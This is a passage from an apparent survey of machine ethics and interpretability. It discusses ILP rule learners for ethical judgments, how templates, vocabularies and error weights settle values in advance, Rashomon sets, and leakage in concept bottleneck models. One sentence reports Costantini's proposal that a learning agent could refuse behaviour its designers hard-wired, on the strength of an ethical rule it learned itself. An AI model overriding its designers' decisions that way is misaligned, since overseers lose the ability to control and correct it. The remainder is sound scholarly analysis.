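Dyoub and colleagues do not use scores. Their chatbot starts with a few hand-written rules, such as one that says an answer is unethical if it is incorrect. ILED, an incremental ILP learner, then adds rules and revises them after each case that the trainer labels.

In the first case, the chatbot recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence, and the trainer marks this as unethical. The learner's first rule is that every answer is unethical, which fits the single case. In the second case, the answer has supporting evidence and is acceptable, so the learner narrows the rule to answers that lack evidence. The third case is the slogan "Without our product you become fat". The trainer describes it with two predicates, exploitEmotions and spreadFalseBelief, and marks it as unethical. In the fourth case, the answer exploits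 emotions but spreads no false belief, and the trainer marks it as acceptable. The learner now has two rules: an answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or if it spreads a false belief.

So exploiting a customer's emotions doesn't count as unethical by itself, and no later rule could make it so without contradicting the fourth case. Yet Dyoub and colleagues write in the same paper that deliberately evoking fear or sadness to manipulate customers is unethical. Perhaps they meant exploitEmotions to cover any emotional appeal, including harmless ones. But "exploit" is a thick term, and a reader who takes it in its ordinary sense will think the trainer approved of manipulation. Even with all the rules and examples visible, one can't tell which meaning was intended.

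In a follow-up, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020), in *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, used five cases to learn the rule

`unethical(A) ← answer(A), claim(A), not verifiedcertificate(A)`

under which it is unethical to make a claim about a product without a verified certificate. "Competent ethical judges" from the domain evaluate the scenarios. The interface also prints a justification, in effect "unethical, because you claim this is a healthy way to lose weight and there is no verified certificate for it". That is a faithful account of which conditions held. It doesn't explain why a certificate should be the test, or who would have to issue one. The example conversations also mention the product's price, but the learner could use only predicates about claims and certificates, so no number of cases would have taught it that an answer can be unethical because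 of overcharging.

These demonstrations use a few invented exchanges. In 2019 Dyoub and colleagues still listed a test in real chat as future work. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) extends the approach to a system that monitors conversations. The system's developers first encode a company's code of conduct, and ILP supplies a rule when the code has none for the case.

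### Ethical rule learners of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly changed who supplies the judgments and in what form. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), an agent learns from an authority called a moral judge. The agent has a ranked set of default rules, each linking a reason to an obligation. When the agent violates an obligation, the judge corrects it by identifying the rule it should have followed. The agent adds that rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it had acted on.

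This avoids the hidden score, since the judge has to name a reason instead of rating a duty from −2 to +2. A reader can also inspect the ranking directly. The judge can be a person, a group, or, for testing, a module of hand-written rules, in which case the agent can at best learn the ethics a programmer has already written.

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected judgments on 300 scenarios from 101 members of the public rather than from ethicists. Participants could blame an action, support it or stay neutral. Their system, COMETH, groups scenarios with similar distributions of judgments and treats each group as a moral context for that action. It uses a language model to abstract the meaning of the scenarios. COMETH matched the majority's judgment about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as a language model prompted directly. Because it works with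 distributions, it can keep the disagreement that MedEthEx's designers excluded by using only cases with a consensus. But the researchers chose the six core actions and the three rules they might break: do not kill, do not deceive, do not break the law. A participant who thought the real issue in a scenario was cruelty or unfairness could express this only as more or less blame.

Law is a natural field for related work because legislators and courts have already supplied much of the vocabulary. *XAI-LAW* (2026) uses logic programming to model and explain legal decisions, and ILP to learn rules from example decisions. *Towards practical ethics for AI* (Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues, 2026) reviews about two decades of machine ethics and proposes a modular framework for deriving practical rules from experience, with medical case studies. It suggests that moral norms might emerge from reasoning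 about particular situations and evolve over time.

Rules that evolve are also harder to inspect, because the version somebody approved may not be the one in use a month later. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, had already argued that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn, and proposed that these agents also monitor themselves while running. A designer specifies conditions that should hold over given periods and countermeasures to take if they fail. The monitoring covers only what the designer considers relevant. Costantini also envisages that an agent could use it to refuse behaviour its designers had hard-wired, if that behaviour violated an ethical rule the agent had learned since.

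## Vocabulary, templates and error costs: how the choice of possible rules settles values in advance

A rule learner can only return rules from a set its builders choose. The builders usually fix this set before entering any cases, and they also decide what makes one rule better than another. Either decision can settle an ethical question that does not come up in any of the cases.

### The formal task

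*Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) defines the input to an ILP system as a triple $(E, B, \mathcal{H})$ of examples, background knowledge and a hypothesis space, which is the set of all rule sets that the learner may consider. A cost function assigns a cost to each of these hypotheses, and a hypothesis $h$ is optimal if

$$\text{cost}_{E,B}(h) \le \text{cost}_{E,B}(h') \quad \text{for every } h' \in \mathcal{H}.$$

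The paper uses the cost $(fp + fn, \text{size})$. False positives ($fp$) are negative examples that $h$ and $B$ together entail, and false negatives ($fn$) are positive examples that they fail to entail. Size is the number of literals (individual conditions and conclusions) in the rules. The learner minimises total errors and uses size only to break ties.

So "optimal" means best within $\mathcal{H}$ according to the chosen cost function. Two teams with the same cases and verdicts can get different optimal rules if they allowed different candidate rules or weighted errors differently. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) notes that most systems also assume the background knowledge is perfect. If someone has entered a false fact about a patient, the learner will search for rules that fit that fact.

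### What templates exclude

An unrestricted hypothesis space is infinite, so builders have to limit it. The most popular method is the mode declaration, for example

`modeb(2, parent(+person, -person))`

The "b" means the predicate may appear in a rule's body. The number, called the recall, is the most times a rule may use the predicate. "+person" requires a person the rule has already introduced, while "-person" can introduce a new one.

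Each of these parts excludes some rules before the learner is given any cases. Cropper and Dumančić suggest a recall of two for "parent" because a person has at most two parents. That is harmless in a rule about genetics, but a rule about who must consent to a child's operation might also need to cover a step-parent with legal responsibility. Types can exclude more. If the builders declare `harms(+action, -person)` and do not class animals as persons, no learned rule can use this predicate to count harm to a dog, however many acts of cruelty to dogs the trainer marks as wrong.

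The list of permitted predicates usually matters most. In the 2019 version of their customer-service chatbot, Dyoub and colleagues allowed only three predicates in the body of a rule about unethical answers: lacking supporting evidence, spreading a false belief and exploiting emotions. The templates contain no negated versions of these predicates, so each feature can only count against an answer. Within these limits, rules can express just 20 policies, including labelling every answer unethical and labelling none unethical. None of the 20 takes account of a customer's privacy or age.

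Metarules are a stricter kind of template. They fix the shape of a rule and leave only the predicates open, as in the "chain" metarule

$$P(A,B) \leftarrow Q(A,C), R(C,B).$$

Given the relation "parent" and some examples of grandparents, a learner can fill in the letters to get "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of C and C is a parent of B". With only this metarule, it could never produce the care-home rule about harm without consent, because that rule has one-argument predicates and a "not". *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel, 2020), which introduced an ILP system called Popper, describes choosing which metarules to use as the major problem with them. Popper's default is less restrictive, since the user only states which predicates may appear in a rule's head and which in its body.

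Builders also set size limits. In *HyDI*, Flügel and Mossakowski (2026) used Popper to learn rules for classifying molecules and allowed at most two clauses per class, with up to eight conditions and six variables in each clause. Limiting the number of clauses limits the number of separate grounds for a verdict. GenEth's published driving principle has five clauses, so these settings would have excluded it.

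A loose bias makes the search intractable, and Cropper and Dumančić report that too much irrelevant background knowledge makes learning worse. But being strict requires the builders to decide in advance what is irrelevant, and in ethics people often disagree about that.

### Leaving out one feature

GenEth's driving cases can show what happens when builders omit a feature that matters. Anderson and Anderson scored two actions, taking control of the car and leaving the driver in control, on five features, including the prevention of imminent harm, which they could have overlooked.

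The table below gives the scores for taking control minus the scores for leaving the driver in control. The numbered cases use the published scores. The fast hospital trip is an added case that combines the speed scores of case 5 with the harm scores of case 3.

| Case | Right action | Collision, lane, autonomy, speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave | (0, 0, −2, 0) | 0 |
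| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0) | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave | (0, 0, −2, 2) | −2 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4) | 0 |
| Added: driver greatly exceeds the limit on the way to a hospital | Leave | (0, 0, −2, 4) | −2 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0) | 2 |

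Without the harm column, a learner can still fit cases 1, 2, 3 and 5 perfectly. For example, its rule could be to take control if this improves the lane score by at least 1 or the speed score by at least 3, and otherwise to leave the driver alone. The ethicist presumably excused the driver in case 3 because of the passenger. The rule cannot express that reason, and reads instead like a sensible policy of tolerating mild speeding.

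In the added case, the driver racing to the hospital now has the same description as the reckless driver in case 5, (0, 0, −2, 4). A rule uses only the description, so every possible rule must treat the two drivers alike. Any rule that gets case 5 right will also take control from the hospital driver, however good the learning algorithm is.

With the harm feature restored, the published principle distinguishes between the two drivers. Its speed-limit clause applies only if the harm difference is at least −1. Taking control from the reckless driver satisfies it. Taking control from the hospital driver has a harm difference of −2, so it fails this clause, and it also fails the other four. Leaving the hospital driver in control satisfies the clause about preventing imminent harm.

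Of cases 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, only case 6 would reveal that the harm feature is missing. Without that feature, case 6 has the same description as case 1, (0, 0, −2, 0), but the opposite action is right. No rule can produce both verdicts, so GenEth would report a contradiction. The omission would therefore be discovered only if somebody thought of a case like case 6.

Even a contradiction does not show which feature is missing. Both actions in case 6 have a published score of 0 for preventing a collision, although the car is about to hit someone. An ethicist could resolve the contradiction by changing these scores to +1 for taking control and −1 for leaving the driver in control, but the two speeding drivers would still be indistinguishable.

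A missing predicate can also go unnoticed because another one happens to stand in for it. One of Flügel and Mossakowski's classes consists of steroids with a spatial arrangement called β at position 6. They had no predicate for β, but they had one for "CIP code R", a different way of labelling spatial arrangements. The two labels don't consistently match, but they do for most of the steroids in their data, and they accepted a rule based on CIP code R as a good one. This approximation may be tolerable in chemistry. But if an ethical learner had no predicate for coercion and used "signed without a lawyer" instead, its rule would look complete and still miss anyone whose own lawyer helped pressure them.

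### What an error costs

By default, Popper as Flügel and Mossakowski use it adds up the size of a hypothesis and its errors. They extended this cost with separate weights for the two kinds of error:

$$\text{cost}(h) = \text{size}(h) + \alpha\,FN(h) + \beta\,FP(h).$$

Suppose a rule about unethical conduct wrongly condemns one harmless training case, and exempting it would take two extra conditions. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the exemption adds 2 to the cost and removes 1, so the learner keeps the mistake. With $\beta = 3$, it adds 2 and removes 3, so the learner includes the exemption. The cost $(fp + fn, \text{size})$ would also favour the exemption, because it uses size only to break ties. The weights therefore determine how many people a rule must wrongly condemn before the learner adds an exception. People whose circumstances are rare in the training data are the most likely to be left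 without one.

Most ILP systems prefer short rules in some form. Cropper and Dumančić, following Pedro Domingos, distinguish two arguments for this. The first is that if two hypotheses do equally well on *new* cases, the simpler one is preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. This is largely uncontroversial. Most ILP systems rely on the second argument, that if two hypotheses do equally well on the *training* examples, the simpler one will probably do better on new cases. Taken literally, this is provably false. Short rules are easier to inspect, but in ethics much of the content is in the exceptions, which make rules longer.

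Flügel and Mossakowski's results show how much the error weights can matter. They ran the learner with $(\alpha, \beta)$ set to (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), and all three settings produced a rule for 508 classes. When missing a true member was weighted more heavily, the rules caught 88% of true members on average. When wrongly including a molecule was weighted more heavily, they caught only 67%, and the average share of accepted molecules that belonged to the class rose only from 71% to 73%. For the steroid class, with the same examples and predicates, the first setting gave a rule that caught every member but was right about only 60% of the molecules it accepted, while the second gave a rule that never accepted a wrong molecule but missed a third of the members.

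If the learner were defining "impermissible" instead of a class of steroids, a false negative would permit a wrong and a false positive would forbid something acceptable. How to weigh these errors against each other is the problem of inductive risk discussed earlier. In this formula, two numbers set the weights, and anyone who publishes a learned rule could easily publish those numbers too.

They might not be the only weights that count, though. Flügel and Mossakowski used the three settings to get a variety of rules, and then selected among them by F1 score,

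$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of true positives. This measure counts both kinds of error equally, whatever weights produced the rule. An inspector who looked only at $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would miss it. Some learners, including a system called FastLAS, let users write their own scoring function, which at least gives people one definite place to look.

### Choosing among equally accurate rules

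Fixing the vocabulary, templates and costs may still leave many hypotheses that are about equally good. In the driving example without the harm feature, a speed threshold of 4 fits the four cases as well as a threshold of 3, but the two rules give different results for any driver for whom the difference is exactly 3.

Researchers call the set of near-best models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. A common definition is

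$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \epsilon, S) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : L_S(h) \le L_S(h_S) + \epsilon\},$$

where $L_S(h)$ is the error rate of $h$ on the data $S$, $h_S$ is the model with the lowest error rate, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. The tolerance decides which models count as equally good, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that it depends on the application.

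*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) presents ways to list or sample near-best sets of if-then rules. For the COMPAS data on re-arrest, the accuracy of these rule sets ranged from 56% to 65%, which is a loose standard for "near-best". But the paper also picks out two that are close in accuracy and far apart in statistical parity by race, a measure that compares how often a model gives each group a particular prediction. A court given either one could read all of it without learning that the other existed.

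The choice between equally accurate models can look arbitrary to the people affected. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan that one model denies and another would approve. It cites earlier findings that such disagreement is greatest near the boundary between the two decisions and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

The problem may be milder in practice than in theory. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. They trained readable alternatives, which add up whole-number points for each risk factor, and collected 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. The points differed considerably from model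 to model, but two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, and most of the rest were close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo suggest that this agreement may be partly due to the requirements they imposed beforehand. For example, they allowed no negative points, which guarantees that progress in rehabilitation can never raise someone's risk score. This restricts the hypothesis space much as a template does, and here the value judgment is deliberate and the researchers explain it.

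For the remaining 30%, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models assigns, so the system predicts that someone will reoffend only if all 78 models predict it. Among people released in 2019, this gave a false positive rate of 28%, compared with an average of 43% for single models trained without the search for smaller group differences. The false negative rate was 31% instead of 17%. Singh and Castillo defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and they acknowledge that it reduces public safety. The policy also makes the tolerance $\epsilon$ more important. A larger $\epsilon$ counts more models as "equally accurate", and because each added model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, the system becomes more lenient.

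Builders could at least report how many people the choice affects, and they may not need to find every model to do so. In one experiment in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small but varied sets of models gave nearly the same estimates of disagreement as a set of about two million decision trees.

### Can the learner invent its own vocabulary?

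Defenders of ILP can reply that a learner need not depend on the vocabulary people give it. Some systems perform predicate invention, introducing new predicates and learning definitions for them. In Cropper and Dumančić's example, a learner has only the relations "mother" and "father" and must define "grandparent". Without invention it needs four rules, one for each combination, with 12 literals in total. With invention it can first define a new relation, `inv`, that holds between two people whenever one is the other's mother or father. A single rule then covers all four combinations: someone is a grandparent if two `inv` links in a row lead to the grandchild. This version has seven literals, and a person reading it will see that `inv` means "parent".

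Inventing predicates lets a learner build a long rule out of several short ones, so the learner can reach some rules that size limits or metarules would otherwise exclude. But it can't add information about the cases. Whether `inv` holds between two people depends entirely on the facts about mothers and fathers. Similarly, any predicate built from the four remaining driving scores would have the same value for the reckless driver and the hospital driver, who have the same four scores.

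People also still constrain how systems invent predicates. In some systems the user must declare in advance the number and types of an invented predicate's arguments, which, as Cropper and Dumančić remark, "rather defeats the point". *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible system, which learned to cross a grid containing lava in a computer game. By its 23rd step it had 43 clauses, 28 of which defined invented predicates. Users still choose the metarules and assign types to the original predicates, though the system can sometimes make up for a missing metarule by combining others.

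The system labels the predicates it invents `p1`, `p2` and so on. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues interpret `p2` as "moving" and `p5` as moving into lava, and elsewhere mention a learned concept of "danger", apparently `p5` again. These readings are plausible, and anyone can check them against the definitions. But "danger" implies something to be avoided, which the definition doesn't include. This would matter in an ethical rule. For example, a learner for a care home might invent a predicate that holds for residents who live alone and have refused help twice. One reader might call it "vulnerable" and another "independent", and they would probably disagree about whether a rule that overrides these residents' wishes is acceptable.

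If a neural network supplies the meaning of an invented predicate, there is no definition to check. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, 2026) discusses a robotics system of this kind whose developers say its predicates are hard to interpret.

### A robot with a published list of inputs

Borys and Stepanova's own system learns from demonstrations to build towers of blocks. They are unusually open about what it needs from people, stating that the user specifies the predicate vocabulary, the concepts to learn and the language biases, and that the link between symbols and the physical state is given.

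The learner had to define three predicates: which material belongs at each height, what counts as a tower, and where towers may stand. For each one, the researchers chose which other predicates could appear in its definition. They also fixed the order of learning, so that the definition of a tower could use the rule about materials. They wrote the overall goal by hand. No training example showed where wooden blocks go, so they added that rule to the background knowledge.

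With these inputs, the system needed an average of 243 demonstrations to recover all three definitions exactly. When the researchers selected the demonstrations by hand, 77 were enough. Borys and Stepanova say the system's main limitation is its lack of autonomy, and they hope to automate inventing predicates and choosing biases.

They could check whether the learned rules were exactly right because they had written the correct rules beforehand and generated the demonstrations from them. Designers of an ethical rule learner have no agreed set of correct rules to compare with, so they can't use this test to find out whether their vocabulary was adequate.

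## Concept bottleneck models: who defines the concepts, and what else passes through them

The rule learners above receive their predicates as ready-made facts about each case. A concept bottleneck model receives only the names of its concepts and has to learn from labelled examples when each concept applies to a photograph, a scan or a piece of text. People therefore make judgments before training begins, both in choosing the concepts and in deciding which examples count as having them. Training then adds the complication of leakage.

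### From image to concepts to answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name, though researchers had built similar models for faces and animals by 2009. Each training example consists of an input $x$, labels $c$ for $k$ concepts, and the correct answer $y$. A network $g$ predicts the concepts from the input, and a much smaller part $f$ computes the answer from those predictions alone:

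$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Koh and colleagues used two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows patients at risk of knee arthritis. The earlier arthritis example comes from this task, in which the model predicts ten features and then a severity grade. The second dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

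They compared three ways of training. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels while $f$ learns to get the answer from the true labels. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

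where $L_Y$ measures errors in the answer and $L_{C_j}$ measures errors in concept $j$. The builders choose $\lambda$, which sets how much concept errors count against answer errors. At $\lambda = 0$ the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary black box. Koh and colleagues picked the values that gave the most accurate answers while keeping concept accuracy high, which were 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two values, notes that its results depend heavily on them.

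The models were about as accurate as black boxes. On the X-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on a four-grade scale, compared with 0.441 for the black box. On the birds, the jointly trained model misidentified 20% of photographs, the independently trained model 24%, and the black box 17.5%. The concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. In an experiment where each species had its own kind of background during training and a different one in the test, the jointly trained model got 48% of the test photographs wrong and the black box 63%.

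Models pass $\hat{c}$ to $f$ in different forms. A hard concept is 0 or 1, and a soft concept is a probability, such as 0.7. Some models instead pass a logit, the unbounded number that the network converts to a probability.

The main attraction of the design is that users can intervene on the concepts. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an X-ray is really a smudge, she can set that concept to zero and $f$ will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels, and correcting two of the ten lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model on the X-rays with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing its predicted concepts with the labels made its grades slightly worse. This means $f$ was also using information in the predicted scores other than the labeled concepts.

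### Who chose the concepts and who applied them

Radiologists supplied both the knee features and the severity grade, which they assign using those features. Koh and colleagues describe such medical tasks as "often normatively defined" by standard concepts, meaning that the profession has agreed to treat bone spurs as a sign of osteoarthritis. This agreement makes the concept list easy to justify, but a model built on the list can't be used to test the definition.

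Two radiologists graded each X-ray. A third stepped in if they disagreed about whether the grade reached 2, the standard threshold for the disease, or about the direction of change over time. If the third agreed with neither, all three met to reach a consensus. In any other disagreement, for example between grades 2 and 3, the more senior reader's grade stood. Two readers also assessed joint space narrowing, but only one assessed each of the other features, such as bone spurs, so the data contain no disagreements about them.

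Some labels don't record an observation, because the Initiative assessed most features only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. They also dropped eight of the 18 features, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays. These features were too rare to learn, and keeping them made the grades less accurate. As a result, the model's explanation can't include cysts, even for a patient who has one.

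Each bird label came from a single crowdworker without expert training, and some workers called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was. They acknowledge that males, females and young birds of one species can look different. After the vote, a concept label describes what is typical of the species, even if the photograph shows something else. This does little harm with crows, but a company that treated job applicants the same way would label every rejected applicant "unmotivated" if most of them had received that label.

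Even expert labels can depend on what the expert thought worth writing down. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the concept labels come from radiologists' written reports, so a finding the report does not mention has no clear label. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) points out that a lay person can recognise some of these concepts, such as fractures, while others require a nurse, a physician or a radiologist. The choice of concepts therefore also determines who can correct the model.

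Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and listed the ten datasets those papers use most. They judged that eight of the ten include subjective concepts. The dataset of bird photographs is by far the most popular, appearing in 72 papers.

### When the concept is itself a verdict

In content moderation, concepts free of evaluation are hard to find. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck for recognising hate speech and counter speech (replies that offer facts, warn of consequences or encourage empathy). A language model scores each text on a set of concepts, and a further step turns the scores into a classification. The paper stresses how much the task depends on social and cultural context. If one of the concepts were "insulting", for example, the problem of thick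 terms would recur, but with a language model deciding where the term applies.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) examines a model that detects toxic comments in more detail. When the researchers removed the concepts that most supported a correct verdict of "toxic", the predicted probability of toxicity dropped substantially, which shows that the model uses its concepts. Yet the paper warns that "a concept bottleneck is not automatically less biased." To reduce the bias, the researchers trained a filter on the concept scores to preserve the original predictions, reduce false alarms related to identity groups, and make the verdict less sensitive to swapping one identity for another. These aims conflict to some extent, so whoever weights them is choosing how many of the original verdicts to give up for more equal treatment. A list of concept scores does not show that choice. It also does not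 show who decided that strongly dismissive rhetoric is acceptable, a decision that leads the paper to count toxic verdicts on such rhetoric as false alarms.

Builders can also restrict how a model uses its concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph to specify which concepts may influence which answers, and the network has no other connections between concepts and answers. A bank could use such a graph to stop "nationality" from directly affecting a loan decision. The graph is a good place for a value judgment because an outsider can read it and object to it.

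Restrictions of this kind can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Skirzyński and colleagues built an artificial task, described below, in which having knees counts against one answer. They then required the weight on knees to be zero or positive, as a practitioner reasonably might, and training set it to zero. The model's training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose because it had been bad at detecting knees. The damage appeared only when they corrected the model's concepts. Full corrections improved the unrestricted model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but the restricted model's by only 1 or 2.

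### Concept lists written by language models

Many builders now ask a language model to write the concept list. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, the researchers query the model six times for each image category, using three types of prompt. They then delete concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a category's name, or near-duplicates of one another. On a standard set of 100 image categories, this cut the list from about 26 concepts per category to about 17.

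These filters test length and wording, so they would delete "acted under threat from an employer" for being too long but keep "acted badly". They also let through some strange entries. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) collected examples from published lists for the bird photographs, including "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a diamond, and several kinds of song, which no photograph can show. Two of the entries are opinions that the language model generated without being asked for any, "adds color and life to our forests" and "cawing can be quite loud and annoying".

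*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared concept lists generated by language models with general, predefined ones. With each of four image networks, models using the predefined list were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate. The paper reports that language models introduce spurious and hallucinated associations. Somebody had to write the general lists too, but they at least were not tailored to an idea of what each category is like.

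A stricter test is to replace the concepts with random words. If the answers remain about as accurate, their accuracy did not depend on the concept names. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses random phrases, generated without reference to the dataset, as a baseline for this test.

Random words might do well because of how the scores are computed. Many models without human concept labels rely on a network such as CLIP, which converts images and phrases into vectors. A concept's score is the similarity between the image's vector $v$ and the phrase's vector. If the rows of a matrix $T$ are the phrase vectors, the scores are $s = Tv$. Common versions of CLIP use vectors of 512 or 768 numbers. With at least that many phrases whose vectors point in sufficiently different directions, $s$ determines $v$ exactly, so a linear $f$ can use everything in $v$ whatever the phrases mean. Seventeen concepts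 for each of 100 categories is about 1,700 phrases, more than enough. Builders can prevent this by using fewer phrases or limiting how many scores $f$ may combine.

### Measuring what else a score carries

Leakage has a precise definition in terms of mutual information. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and the mutual information $I(c, y)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears when one learns $c$. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the task leakage of concept $i$ as

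$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\ U(\hat{c}_i) - U(c_i)\big), \qquad \text{where } U(a) = \frac{I(a, y)}{H(y)}.$$

Here $U(a)$ is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that $a$ removes, so the leakage is positive when the model's score reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. Inter-concept leakage is the corresponding quantity for what two concepts reveal about each other:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ M(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - M(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad \text{where } M(a, b) = \frac{I(a, b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

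For example, a hypothetical hiring model might have one soft concept, "relevant experience", and be trained on 100 past decisions in which managers rejected every applicant who had taken a career break.

| Applicants (25 in each group) | Truly experienced? | Model's score | Past decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, no break | Yes | 0.9 | Invite |
| Experienced, career break | Yes | 0.7 | Reject |
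| Inexperienced, no break | No | 0.3 | Reject |
| Inexperienced, career break | No | 0.1 | Reject |

The final step invites anyone who scores above 0.8. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 both count as "experienced", since the cut-off for that concept is 0.5, but the difference between them records career breaks. The model therefore uses career breaks to decide whom to invite. It still appears to hire on experience alone, because the concept is right for all 100 applicants and the model reproduces all 100 decisions.

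The formula detects this. The uncertainty about the decision is 0.81 bits. True experience removes 0.31 bits, or 38%, of it and the model's score removes all of it, so the task leakage is $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a cruder measure, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. True experience alone can predict at most 75 of the 100 decisions correctly, so by this measure the leakage is 0.25. If "career break" were a second concept on the list, with hard and accurate predictions, the experience score would also have an inter-concept leakage of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$.

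Suppose a recruiter reviews an applicant whose score for the concept "experienced" is 0.7, confirms that the applicant is experienced, and sets the score to 1. The model's output changes from "reject" to "invite", although the recruiter has only confirmed the model's own prediction about the applicant's experience.

Ordinary accuracy figures may not show this at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both models predicted the concepts and the answers almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the first model lost no accuracy, while the second lost 67 percentage points.

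Leakage had several causes. One was a low $\lambda$, and another was a concept score that could hold more information than a yes-or-no concept needs. Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The remaining cause was an overly simple $f$. Builders often make $f$ a weighted sum so that people can read it, but if the true relationship between concepts and answer is more complicated, training tends to push the complication into the concept scores. This happened in seven of nine comparisons, so a more readable final step can make the concepts less trustworthy.

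*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the fault lies in the training objective, which rewards each component $z_j$ for predicting concept $c_j$ but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, one component could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. The paper proposes penalising $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information about the input that remains in the component once the concept is known. In the hiring example, this would push the scores 0.9 and 0.7 together, since both groups are experienced.

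Their title overstates the case a little, because hard concepts with independent training do form a bottleneck. A 0 or a 1 for "experience" cannot also encode career breaks, although the network may still have learned the wrong cue for "experience", a problem related to reasoning shortcuts. The argument applies to the soft and logit models that many people use. Almudévar and colleagues also point out that a logit has no finite value for "yes", since a probability of 1 corresponds to infinity. When someone corrects a concept in such a model, the software typically inserts a number near the top of the range it saw in training, so the corrected score depends partly on an engineering convention.

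### Robots with unfamiliar feet

In real data, nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the answer, so Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of two types of fictional robots, Glorps and Drents, from a rule they had written. A black-box model identified 88% of the robots correctly. The table gives the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model with five different concept lists, before and after they replaced every concept the model was unsure of with its true value.

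| Concept list | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts an annotator would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

In the second row, the annotator's sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. For those robots, every foot concept on the list was false, so the model could not record whether their feet were pointed or flat. Even with the listed concepts corrected, the model identified only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest. Three other, more elaborate designs let extra information through, but they did not beat the black box with this list either. One of them encoded the missing foot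 shape, but in a form that its final step could not use.

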